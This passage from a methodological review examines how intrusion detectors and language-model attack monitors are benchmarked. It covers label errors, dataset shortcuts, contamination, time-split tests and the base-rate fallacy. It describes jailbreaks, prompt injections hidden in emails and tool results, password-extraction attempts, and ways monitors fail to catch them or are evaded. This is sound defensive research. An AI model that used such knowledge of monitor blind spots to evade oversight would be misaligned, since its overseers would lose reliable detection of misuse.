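The scores rose partly because the team counted "attempted" flows as benign when calculating them, which changed what the classifier had to find. The higher scores therefore do not mean that it became better at finding attacks in general. Counting these flows as benign is reasonable for a detector that judges each flow separately, but an operator would surely want to know that a machine on the network keeps trying to reach a botnet, even if it gets no answer. On the original data, the classifier had learned to recognise the refused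 connections more than the botnet's traffic. The detailed results also cover only one type of classifier, so they do not show whether the errors had distorted the ranking of rival detectors.

The table in the correction lists 447,362 "attempted" flows, but the reductions in the attack classes add up to only 9,103. The larger number is probably an error, because it exactly matches the drop in benign flows at an earlier stage of the correction.

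*Errors in the CICIDS2017 Dataset and the Significant Differences in Detection Performances* (Lanvin, Gimenez and colleagues, 2022) also reports packets in the wrong order, duplicated packets, and attacks that the builders carried out but did not label. Errors in the recorded packets are harder to fix than errors in CICFlowMeter, because a better program would still receive the same faulty packets. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites Lanvin and colleagues' paper as showing that the errors change detection scores substantially. In *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022), Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined both CICIDS2017 and its 2018 successor. They found many further errors in how the attacks were run and in the features, documentation and labels, and concluded that these cast doubt on the findings of numerous papers. They also released a rebuilt dataset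 and the rules they used to label it.

Each repair creates another version of the benchmark. Differing versions were already a problem before most of the repairs. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) found that no two of the published studies it compared reported the same class sizes for CICIDS2017. Researchers had apparently tested on different selections from the same data, so their scores were not directly comparable. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* uses a corrected release and then removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This leaves 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with 159,023 in Engelen and colleagues' version. The class of distributed flooding attacks is almost the same size in both (95,144 and 95,123), so the difference in port scans is probably due to this cleaning and not to the choice of release. Identical port-scan flows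 may still be separate probes, as Al Tobi and Duncan argued about KDD Cup 99, but they are not independent tests of a detector.

Researchers who know about the faults may still use the data. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) acknowledges problems in CICIDS2017 and two other popular sets, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, but uses all three in its experiments.

### Six signs of a badly designed dataset

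Correcting labels does not help if the attacks are too uniform or too easy. In *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024) looked for such faults in seven widely cited intrusion datasets, including CICIDS2017. They left out KDD Cup 99 and NSL-KDD because the faults in those two were already well known. They inspected more than 65 attack classes by hand, described six warning signs, and devised a quick measure for each.

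| Warning sign | How to measure it | A bad example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor diversity | Group similar flows, then average the similarity of random pairs in each group | CICIDS2017 port scans: 0.99 out of 1 |
| Traffic collapse (a failed attack leaves almost identical flows) | Highest share of near-identical pairs in any group | CICIDS2017 password guessing over SSH: 100% |
| Highly dependent features | Best F1 that a classifier achieves using one feature | CICIDS2017 DoS Hulk: 1.0 |
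| Wrong labels | Share of flows whose four nearest neighbours mostly have a different label | CICIDS2017 infiltration: 81% |
| Unclear ground truth | Share of "attack" flows sent to ports that routine background services use | UNSW-NB15 "generic" attacks: 98% |
| Artificial diversity | Share of packets sent again because of network faults | Bot-IoT: over 34%, when 3% is the usual maximum |

These measures can also raise false alarms. A class may score badly for wrong labels just because it is hard to distinguish from normal traffic. The measure for unclear ground truth wrongly flagged about 20% of cases on one dataset, and similarity scores of around 0.9 are common in ordinary data. For comparison, the team applied four of the measures to a collection of mostly real datasets from other fields and found problems a third as often.

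Flood and colleagues then showed how such faults had affected four published methods.

LUCID, a neural network that detects floods of traffic using 100 numbers from each flow, had an F1 of 0.997 on CICIDS2017. A random forest that used only three simple totals, such as the length of the flow in seconds, had the same score. The dataset's builders had aimed every flooding attack at one web page, so nearly all the server's replies were about 11,595 bytes long. LUCID may well be better on more varied traffic, but this dataset can't be used to test that.

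AJSMA, a method of disguising attacks so that a detector will miss them, was tested on UNSW-NB15, where the protocol and time-to-live values alone separate attacks from benign traffic with 98% accuracy. Flood and colleagues changed those values to match benign traffic. This fooled every model they tried, while AJSMA succeeded 79% of the time against a neural network other than the one it had been fitted to, and 17% of the time against decision trees. UNSW-NB15 came out in 2015, twelve years after Mahoney and Chan had reported the same flaw in the DARPA data.

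A third method, adversarial domain adaptation, is meant to help a detector learn a new kind of attack from a few examples. On UNSW-NB15 it reached 88.0% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for an ordinary network trained for longer. But the supposedly new attacks overlapped heavily with the familiar ones. After the team removed the overlapping flows and the features that revealed which flows were attacks, the method scored 83.5% and the ordinary network 84.4%. This reversal is a more serious problem for a benchmark than a fall in both scores. But the final gap is under a point, so it is stronger evidence that the method lost its advantage than that the ordinary network was better.

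CADE detects cases unlike anything in its training data. In its test on the 2018 successor to CICIDS2017, it had to recognise one kind of attack after training on two others. The features included the time of each flow, which could help identify the attacks because they all took place within short periods. Without the time, CADE's F1 for infiltration attacks fell from 0.9999 to 0.05. On corrected data without the time, it was 0.996, so wrong labels had caused much of the drop in this case. For attacks that guess passwords, the corrected data gave an F1 of 0.50 with the time and zero without it.

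Flood and colleagues reviewed 38 papers from security, networking and data-mining conferences to find out how widespread such problems were. Almost all of the papers used mislabelled or unclear data. Only three showed evidence that anyone had inspected the raw packets, and none mentioned that some of the attacks had failed. Flood and colleagues inferred most of the papers' assumptions from their methods, because few papers stated them. The findings suggest that peer review seldom catches these faults, even at good conferences, but they don't show that the papers' results are wrong.

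### The same faults in test sets for language models

Test sets of prompts avoid some of these problems because prompts don't have to be cut into flows or reduced to 80 statistics, so there is no equivalent of CICFlowMeter's mistake about FIN packets. Anyone who doubts a label can also read the prompt, whereas a row of KDD Cup 99 can't be checked without the original recording. Test sets of agent traces are more prone to errors of this kind, since a logging program could drop or split a tool's output.

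Lack of variety is a recurring problem. The BET collection in BELLS-O repeats a few requests in many disguises, and CICIDS2017 contains a vast number of identical port scans. Goehausen and Sousa dealt with a milder form of the problem when they tried to keep near-copies in the same fold.

Accidental clues to the label also recur across datasets. The fingerprint that probably helped Ministral on BELLS-O came from how the builders made the prompts, just as the time-to-live values came from how Lincoln made its packets. An evaluator has more places to look for such clues in text than in a table, but Flood and colleagues' single-feature test is easy to adapt. If prompt length alone separates most attacks from most benign prompts, a high score on that set is weak evidence that a monitor is good at detecting attacks.

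Unclear labels may be the most serious of the recurring faults, because people can disagree about a prompt even after reading it. For example, a monitor that looks for injections should flag the fairly harmless ones in the deepset collection, but a monitor that looks for harm should not. The correct label for the failed connections in CICIDS2017 similarly depends on whether an attempted attack counts as an attack. Attacks on language models also go out of date. A jailbreak optimised against a particular model stays in the public file after the developer has withdrawn that model, and catching it may be weak evidence that a monitor can catch current attacks.

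Dataset builders check labels, but not always thoroughly. In the 2025 study that preceded BELLS-O, GPT-4 did the first round of labelling and was also one of the systems tested. In BELLS-O itself, two authors approved every harmful and benign request, but one author read only 200 of the 1,000 harmful replies. Even if all 200 labels were right, the error rate in the rest could be as high as 1.9%, based on the Wilson interval. That is larger than the gap between the three leading systems on that task, which are within 0.7 points of each other.

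A few wrong labels can change the comparison between two monitors with similar scores. Monitor A caught 14 attacks that B missed, and B caught 8 that A missed. Suppose a reader examines those 22 prompts, which would take less than an hour, and decides that three of A's 14 are harmless. A has then caught 179 of 197 attacks and B 176, so A's lead falls from six attacks to three. The three prompts also become false alarms for A, raising its total from 10 to 13, while B's stays at 10. Correcting three of the 1,200 labels therefore means that A no longer leads at an equal false-alarm rate, but catches more attacks and raises more false alarms than B.

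## Whether results carry over to new datasets and later attacks

Even with correct labels and a large sample, a buyer can't tell from a test score how a monitor will do on prompts from another source. A company's users write differently from the people whose prompts are in the public datasets, and next year's jailbreaks will differ from last year's. An evaluator can approximate the first difference by testing on a dataset the monitor wasn't trained on, and the second by testing on attacks that appeared after its training ended. Scores usually fall in both kinds of test, but the cause is often hard to identify.

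### The leave-one-dataset-out test

Suppose a developer has K datasets, D₁ to D_K. The test works as follows.

1. Train a monitor on every dataset except D₁.
2. Score it on D₁.
3. Train a fresh monitor on every dataset except D₂ and score it on D₂, and continue until each dataset has served once as the test.

The result for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the monitor trained on everything except Dᵢ, and M is a measure such as accuracy or AUROC. The evaluator can report the K results separately, average them, or pool all the scores and calculate one figure. In cross-validation, by contrast, the monitor has already trained on prompts from every source.

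Researchers were already using this method to study how classifiers handle unfamiliar data. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, applied it to attacks on language models. His 18 datasets contain about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, emails with hidden instructions, and ordinary material such as the Enron company's emails. He merged one small dataset with a near-identical larger one, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. The main probe reads the hidden state of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model at the last token of the user's message.

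This probe's AUROC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912, so a randomly chosen benign prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen attack 8.8% of the time instead of 0.4%. Fomin repeated the comparison on three other models.

| Model whose hidden states the probe reads | AUROC in cross-validation | AUROC with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
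| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

He gives the gaps as 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model imply nearly 17. A developer relying on cross-validation would have judged the four probes equally good and could not have foreseen how unevenly they would do on particular datasets. On InjecAgent, a collection of attacks hidden in the results that tools return to an agent, the Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks and the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

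### How a probe can recognise the dataset

Mosscap, one of the 18 datasets, consists of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. In Fomin's version, every prompt is an attack and begins with the same instructions, which name the password and forbid the chatbot to reveal it. A probe that learns to recognise those instructions will therefore get all the Mosscap prompts right in cross-validation, even if it has learned nothing about how people try to extract passwords. The probe got 99.5% of Mosscap's held-out test prompts right when it had trained on other Mosscap prompts, and 79.4% when it had not.

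This shortcut works because Mosscap is a single-class dataset, meaning all its prompts have the same label. Six of the 17 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so identifying the source of any of these prompts also identifies its label. A probe might recognize the source from an email layout or a phrase that recurs in one dataset. The source is much less informative in a mixed dataset. About 30% of the prompts in SafeGuard are attacks, so a probe that used only the source could do no better than label every prompt benign, which would be right about 70% of the time.

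To test whether the hidden states contain such clues, Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the hidden states directly, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, which converts a hidden state into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, each ideally representing one concept. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

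The clues are therefore available, but a probe might not use them. To test this, Fomin trained a probe on the autoencoder's features and measured how much each feature's weight depended on a single dataset:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

where wⱼ is the weight of feature j after training on everything, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative value means that the feature owes its weight to one dataset. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 fell below 0.5. On Gemma the figure was 22. The count depends on the cutoff, and other reasonable cutoffs give anything from 7 to 28 of the 50 for Llama.

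Switching those 14 features off changed the probe's average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that those features cause the gap. He got stronger evidence by removing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered the probe's accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. If the 16 distinguishing directions carried information only about the source, removing them should have raised accuracy. Without them, detection fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent but rose by 21.4 on LLMail, a collection of attacks hidden in emails. The same directions seem to help the probe recognise both the source and the harm, so it is difficult to remove only the information about the source.

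Fomin tried six other remedies, and none raised accuracy on new datasets by more than 0.7 points. One trained the probe against a classifier that predicted which dataset a prompt came from, so that the probe's features would reveal less about the dataset. Three weighted the training prompts by dataset size or kind of attack. Another balanced the numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and the last switched off the 22 suspect features on Gemma. He did not tune every remedy exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

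### How far to trust the gap

Fomin computed the AUROC of 0.912 by pooling the scores from all 17 rounds, because an AUROC needs both attacks and benign prompts and most of the datasets have only one of the two. But each round used a separately trained probe, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may mean something different from a score of 0.3 from another.

Suppose one probe gives two attacks 0.9 and 0.8 and two benign prompts 0.7 and 0.6, and a second probe, on another dataset, gives two attacks 0.4 and 0.3 and two benign prompts 0.2 and 0.1. Each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Pooling the scores lowers the AUROC to 12/16, or 0.75, because the second dataset's attacks score lower than the first dataset's benign prompts. Cross-validation is less vulnerable to this problem because its five probes train on nearly the same mixture of prompts. The score scales of Fomin's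 probes did vary, with a best threshold of 0.01 on some datasets and 0.73 on another. Some of the 8.4-point gap could therefore come from mismatched scales rather than worse ranking within any dataset.

Mismatched scales can't explain all of it. Each of the six mixed datasets can be scored without pooling, and their AUROCs still ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a set of instructions hidden in emails, code and tables. The published 95% interval for the pooled AUROC, 0.911 to 0.915, does not reflect this variation.

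Fomin also checked whether the gap appeared only on single-class datasets. On datasets with both classes it was 41.1 points, but that figure was dominated by BIPIA, where 95% of prompts are attacks. On the other five, the gap was 12.5 points, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. These figures appear to be differences in accuracy, so they don't establish that the gap is larger than the 8.4 points of AUROC. They do show that the probe loses accuracy on new datasets even where knowing a prompt's source would not reveal its label.

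The accuracy figures for individual datasets deserve less weight because the figures being compared can come from different samples. The 99.5% on Mosscap comes from 27,728 official test prompts, and the 79.4% from a different sample of 10,114. Accuracy on jayavibhav, a mix of attacks and ordinary prompts, fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, also on different samples. If one sample was harder, part of the difference did not come from training. Fomin's employer also has a commercial interest in how people judge rival detectors, but the main finding lowers the score of his own probe, and he released the code.

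A new dataset can also be difficult because the rest of the benchmark contains little like it. Mosscap is the only large collection of password attacks in the benchmark, so leaving it out removes a whole kind of attack from the training data, and even a probe that had learned no shortcuts would do worse on it. When Fomin left out whole categories instead of single datasets, accuracy on plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The two datasets of such requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, are similar enough that training on one prepares a probe for the other.

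There is good evidence of a substantial gap, because it appears in four models and on mixed datasets. Its exact size depends on the datasets and on how the evaluator combines the scores, and its cause is still unclear.

### Rankings that depend on the kind of attack

A drop in every monitor's score would matter less to a buyer if the monitors' ranking stayed the same, as it did for image classifiers tested on new pictures. Fomin's results for two finished Meta products show that buyers can't assume it will. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and LlamaGuard is a guard model for harmful content.

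| Kind of case | Flagged by PromptGuard 2 | Flagged by LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Jailbreaks | 48.5% | 28.9% |
| Injections hidden in emails, code or tables | 37.3% | 27.4% |
| Attempts to extract a password | 100.0% | 15.2% |
| Benign prompts (false alarms) | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The difference in the two products' false-alarm rates can't explain the reversal, because PromptGuard 2 raised fewer false alarms and still caught more attacks in three of the four categories. LlamaGuard's 61-point lead on harmful requests might shrink at a stricter threshold, but it probably wouldn't disappear.

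The reversal is unsurprising given what Meta built each product to detect, but it means that a single overall detection rate depends mainly on the mix of attacks. On a test set of only harmful requests and password attacks, LlamaGuard would have the higher rate if harmful requests made up more than about 58% of the attacks, and PromptGuard 2 would otherwise. Fomin's collection has 920 harmful requests and about 10,100 password attacks, so pooling them would give PromptGuard 2 a detection rate of 95% and LlamaGuard 22%.

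PromptGuard 2's perfect score on password attacks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all 10,100 prompts open with the same instructions. If PromptGuard 2 reacts to those instructions, it would flag every prompt for that reason, and might also flag a harmless question that follows them. The dataset contains no harmless questions, so it can't be used to check this.

Rankings can also depend on the threshold. At its default setting, Fomin's probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks, well ahead of PromptGuard 2, but it raised false alarms on 6.8% of benign prompts. At a higher threshold that matched PromptGuard 2's false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the probe caught only 20.4%. Fomin writes in the paper's introduction that the probe beats PromptGuard 2 on hidden injections at equal false-alarm rates, but in the paper's results at 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and PromptGuard 2 caught 37.3%. The probe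 does beat LlamaGuard on injections at a false-alarm rate of 3.0%, by 60.4% to 27.4%.

### A large fall between two intrusion datasets

In 2018, Said Al-Riyami, Frans Coenen and Alexei Lisitsa ran the same kind of test on network intrusion detectors, with results that looked much worse. They trained detectors on one of two datasets and tested them on the other. The datasets were NSL-KDD, the cleaned version of KDD Cup 99, and gureKDD, which its builders had made from scratch to KDD Cup 99's specifications. Detectors trained and tested on the same dataset had an F1 of about 99%. Across datasets, the best F1 was 36% and most were below 10%. The team concluded that the detectors had learned almost nothing about intrusions that would transfer.

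The team's follow-up, *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems* by Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen, gives a different explanation. They looked for the features that the best and worst decision trees relied on, and found that the two datasets used different names for the same network services. For example, gureKDD labels all web traffic "http", while NSL-KDD divides it among four labels according to the port. NSL-KDD has 70 service labels and gureKDD has 24. A detector trained on one dataset was therefore tested on names that meant something different in the other dataset or that were missing from its training data.

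After the team renamed the services in gureKDD to match those in NSL-KDD, the best F1 was 0.995 for detectors trained on NSL-KDD and 0.951 for those trained on gureKDD. The drop to 36% is therefore poor evidence that intrusion detectors fail on new networks.

The new names may not explain all of the recovery. Before the change, one detector had an accuracy of 96.9% and an F1 of 0.297 on gureKDD, which is possible only if attacks made up less than 4% of the test connections. The later figures, such as an accuracy of 99.3% with an F1 of 0.994, imply a fairly even split between attacks and normal traffic. Al-Riyami and colleagues seem to have used a different selection from gureKDD the second time, and they do not discuss what effect this had.

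Despite the high scores, results for the rarer attacks transferred poorly. When the detectors had to name the type of attack, the best F1 for break-ins from outside the network was 0.46 in one direction and 0.43 in the other. For attempts by ordinary users to gain full control of a machine, it was 0.34 and 0.18. Results for normal traffic and floods, which are far more common, transferred well. Because gureKDD follows the design of KDD Cup 99, moving between these datasets is an easier test than moving to a real company's network.

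Test sets for language models have a similar problem to the naming problem. If one dataset stores an agent's tool results in a separate field and another pastes them into the user's message, a probe may fail on the second because of the layout. An evaluator who finds a large drop in performance on a new dataset should compare the formats before concluding that the monitor hasn't learned to recognize attacks.

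### Monitors that may have seen the test prompts

Only someone who controls the training can leave a dataset out. A buyer who tests a finished product usually doesn't know which public prompts its developer used. If the training data include the test prompts or near copies of them, which researchers call contamination, the product may score well by recalling the answers. The obvious remedy is to write new prompts and compare the product's scores on the new and public sets.

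In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. The margin of error with 145 prompts is about 8 points, so chance can't explain the drop. Young suggests that the model may have been trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the results don't prove it.

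The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are benign but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard model that rarely flags anything would score much higher on the public prompts than on the new ones, even if it had memorised nothing. Young also reports each model's accuracy on all harmful and all benign prompts, which makes it possible to estimate the detection rate for harmful prompts in each set. The estimates below are approximate, because each model's results on the new benign prompts are unknown and the paper's counts of prompts by source add up to 100 more than its total.

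| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection, public (estimate) | Detection, new (estimate) | False alarms, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 8.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% | 8.2% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12.0% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34.3% |
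| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 2.7% |

By this measure, the drops for Qwen3Guard and the other two strong models are real. LlamaGuard-3-8B's apparent 26-point drop largely disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups.

Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how little their scores drop on new prompts, which would favour Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Its score drops little partly because it flags a third of benign prompts. A model that flagged every prompt would have scored 93% on the new set, far above any of the models tested. The three strong models make a fairer comparison because their false-alarm rates are closer to each other. Their ranking on the public prompts is reversed on the new ones, but there are few new prompts and only the gap between the first and last model is large.

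Either memorisation or harder new prompts could produce such a reversal. One of Young's examples of a public prompt asks for a program that secretly uses other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. In the matching example of a new prompt, someone who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get into the supplier database. An honest supplier might send the same message, so a guard model that let it through would not obviously be wrong. Young wrote the new prompts to disguise harmful aims as business or research, and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles that he expected to work.

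Results from BELLS-O suggest that the harder prompts are the main explanation, because Qwen3Guard did well on the requests that the BELLS-O team wrote, which were also new but mostly plain. Qwen3Guard could still have learned a narrow idea of what a harmful request looks like, which would have raised its scores on the public datasets. To separate the explanations, an evaluator could write new plain requests and disguise old public ones as business requests. Failure on the new plain requests would point to memorisation, while failure on the old ones would point to the disguise.

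Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, report an even larger fall. Most of them work for Quickium, the Brazilian company that developed GuardNet, a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. A rival detector they tested, ProtectAI v2, had an F1 of 1.0 on 50 prompts that a language model had written for Quickium, but an F1 of 0 on 200 prompts from JBB-Behaviors, a public set. Neves and colleagues take this as evidence that ProtectAI v2 had memorised known attacks.

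A difference in task explains the result better. ProtectAI v2 detects prompt injections, while JBB-Behaviors consists of plain requests, half of them harmful and half benign. When Fomin tested the same detector, it caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks in his collection but none of the plain harmful requests. A detector that does not flag requests without injections should score 0 on JBB-Behaviors, whatever it has memorised. It is also unlikely to have memorised the 50 prompts, because they belonged to a competitor and were never public, though Neves and colleagues acknowledge that they may have resembled public attacks.

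ProtectAI v2's score of 0 also has a technical problem, because it appears in a table of the best F1 that each detector could reach at any threshold. On a set that is half harmful, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a detection rate of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.67. No detector's best F1 can be lower than that if the thresholds include one low enough to flag everything, so the published 0 must come from a fixed threshold or an incomplete search. GuardNet's own best F1 on JBB-Behaviors was 0.71, only slightly better than flagging every prompt.

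### How random splits let a detector learn from the future

Prompts that first appeared after a monitor's training data were collected can't have been in those data, so testing on them helps guard against contamination. Comparing results on prompts from different dates also lets an evaluator measure how quickly a monitor goes out of date. Malware researchers have worked on this longest, because malware changes constantly and large collections of it come with dates.

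The main danger is splitting the data into training and test sets at random. Suppose criminals release 20 versions of a malicious app over two years. Cross-validation scatters the versions across the folds, so a detector tested on the first version has almost certainly trained on several later ones. No detector could have seen those later versions when the first one appeared, so training on them inflates the detector's score.

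Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, set out three constraints for a realistic test:

- **Training comes first.** Every case in the training data must be older than every case in the test data.
- **Both classes come from the same period.** In each slice of the test data, the malicious and benign apps must date from the same weeks or months. Otherwise a detector can learn to recognise the period, for instance from features of Android that did not exist when the older apps were written.
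- **The test has a realistic share of malware.** The team estimated that about 10% of Android apps are malicious. Developers may change the share in the training data if it helps, but not in the test data.

The team applied these constraints to 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, training on the first year and testing on the other two. The table shows the F1 of two published detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, with 10% malware throughout.

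| How the team divided the data | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-fold cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Tested on apps older than the training apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malicious and benign apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three constraints satisfied | 0.58 | 0.32 |

An unrealistically high share of malware can hide this decay completely. With 90% malware in both training and test data, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.96 even when the training data predated the test data. Flagging every app would have scored 0.95 on such data, so the detectors did little or no better than that.

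To summarise the decay, Pendlebury and colleagues divide the test period into N slots, usually months, calculate a measure such as F1 in each, and take the area under the resulting curve:

AUT(f, N) = 1/(N − 1) · Σₖ [ f(k) + f(k + 1) ] / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

where f(k) is the score in slot k. If F1 is 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55, and the AUT is 0.70. A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT, so the figure doesn't show how steep the decline was. An operator who retrains every month would prefer the first detector, and one who can't retrain might prefer the second.

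The detectors' ranking depended on how they were tested. MaMaDroid ranked above both DREBIN and a neural network that used DREBIN's features when compared by the best scores in the original papers. DREBIN and the network were about equal in cross-validation with a realistic share of malware. Over the 24 test months, the network had an AUT of 0.64, DREBIN 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32, although DREBIN did better than the network for the first few months. Anyone choosing by the published scores would therefore have selected MaMaDroid, which performed worst over time. Retraining helps only partly, as an extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

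### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) ran a time-ordered test of language model monitors in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They collected about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts dated between February and December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Performance declined much less steeply than it did for Android malware, but a miss rate 27 times as high would matter to anyone who had relied on the original figure.

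The team also tested a way to keep the detector current with no human help after the first month. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts and then retrained on its own labels. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this raised the average detection rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, the same as retraining on correct labels. The method works only if attacks change slowly enough for the current detector to recognise most of the next week's jailbreaks. If a completely new kind appeared, the detector would label it benign and then retrain on that wrong label.

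Piet and colleagues therefore built a separate check for new kinds of attack, based on what a prompt does to a language model. When a reply seems harmful, the check replaces the harmful request in the prompt with ten others in turn, covering different kinds of harm, and sends each version to a small model. If the replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak that works with any request. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the check missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the retrained detector did, but it caught some program-optimised attacks that the detector had missed.

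About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The team had no record of how often people used each template, so they drew ten a day at random, favouring those with many votes or a recent surge, and added a different harmful request to each. A template that became popular in March can therefore turn up again in October, so the October miss rate mixes familiar templates with new ones. The rate for new ones alone is probably higher.

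The benign prompts come almost entirely from WildChat, while nearly all the jailbreaks come from other websites. The detector could therefore have learned to recognise WildChat, even though the dates match, as the second of the malware constraints requires. This may be one reason its miss rate started so low. PromptGuard, an earlier version of Meta's classifier, had no chance to learn the quirks of these sources. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 13.1% of the same jailbreaks, compared with 2.0% for the detector trained on the first month.

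Building a detector on a language model also makes it harder to keep later attacks out of the training data. Piet and colleagues made their detector by further training Llama 3.2, which Meta released in 2024, so the model's original training data may already have included discussions of the 2023 jailbreaks. A strict test would use only jailbreaks that appeared after that original data ended, and the detector's performance might then decay faster.

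The study also assumes that attackers don't know about the detector, so it measures how jailbreaks changed for other reasons, such as improvements in the chatbots. Attackers trying to evade the detector could make it outdated much sooner. The team mostly compared versions of one detector, so the results don't show whether the ranking of rival monitors would change from month to month, as it did for DREBIN and the neural network.

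## Whether a false-alarm rate holds on real traffic

Monitor A flagged 1% of the benign prompts in its test set. Real traffic contains much less misuse than the test set, so when a company deploys A, nearly all of its flags may be mistakes even if it still flags only 1% of benign prompts. That rate may also change when the prompts come from the company's own users.

### Precision when misuse is rare

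Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), calculated how the rarity of break-ins on a computer network affects the share of alarms that are real. He imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records. If a detector catches all 20 of those records and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms will be real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, only about 2% will be. Most people find this surprising because they judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare break-ins are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

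Bayes' rule gives the precision from the prevalence π, the detection rate D and the false-alarm rate F. It divides the real flags, π · D, by all flags, real and false:

precision = π · D / [ π · D + (1 − π) · F ]

The same rule is easier to use as a ratio:

real flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) · D/F

For monitor A, D/F is 0.91/0.01, or 91. Its test set had one attack for every five benign prompts, so A raised 91/5 = 18.2 correct flags for each false one, a precision of 94.8%. If a million real conversations included 100 cases of misuse, then with the same detection and false-alarm rates, A would catch 91 of them and flag 1% of the other 999,900 conversations, which is 9,999 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 91/10,090, or 0.9%.

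Monitor B would catch 88 cases with the same number of false alarms, for a precision of 0.87%. So A's three-point lead in detection makes almost no difference to the person reading the flags. Halving the false-alarm rate would nearly double the precision. For half of A's flags to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless conversation in 11,000. The test set is far too small to confirm such a rate, because even with no false alarms on 1,000 benign prompts, the true rate could be as high as 0.4%.

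Axelsson thought that security staff would soon ignore a detector that was usually wrong. Nobody had tested this on security staff, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting the alarms by the time half were false. Checking alerts also takes time. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, uses a published estimate that an analyst can check 12 alerts an hour. At that pace, A's 10,090 flags would take about 840 hours to check. Erbacher calculates that one typical network detector would need nearly 37,000 analysts on each shift, but this counts every flagged packet as a separate alert, and a real system would group many of them.

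The rate of 100 cases in a million is only an illustration, as were Axelsson's two break-ins a day. Prevalence depends on whether the reviewer counts conversations or accounts. Someone who misuses a chatbot may do so in dozens of conversations, so a reviewer who looks for accounts with repeated flags could get much better precision than one who reads each flag separately.

### Scores that depend on the mix of cases

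F1 and accuracy also change with the prevalence of misuse. The table shows monitor A's scores at four prevalence levels, with its detection rate fixed at 91% and its false-alarm rate at 1%.

| Share of cases that are misuse | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a monitor that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (the test set) | 94.8% | 0.93 | 97.7% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 47.9% | 0.63 | 98.9% | 99.0% |
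| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
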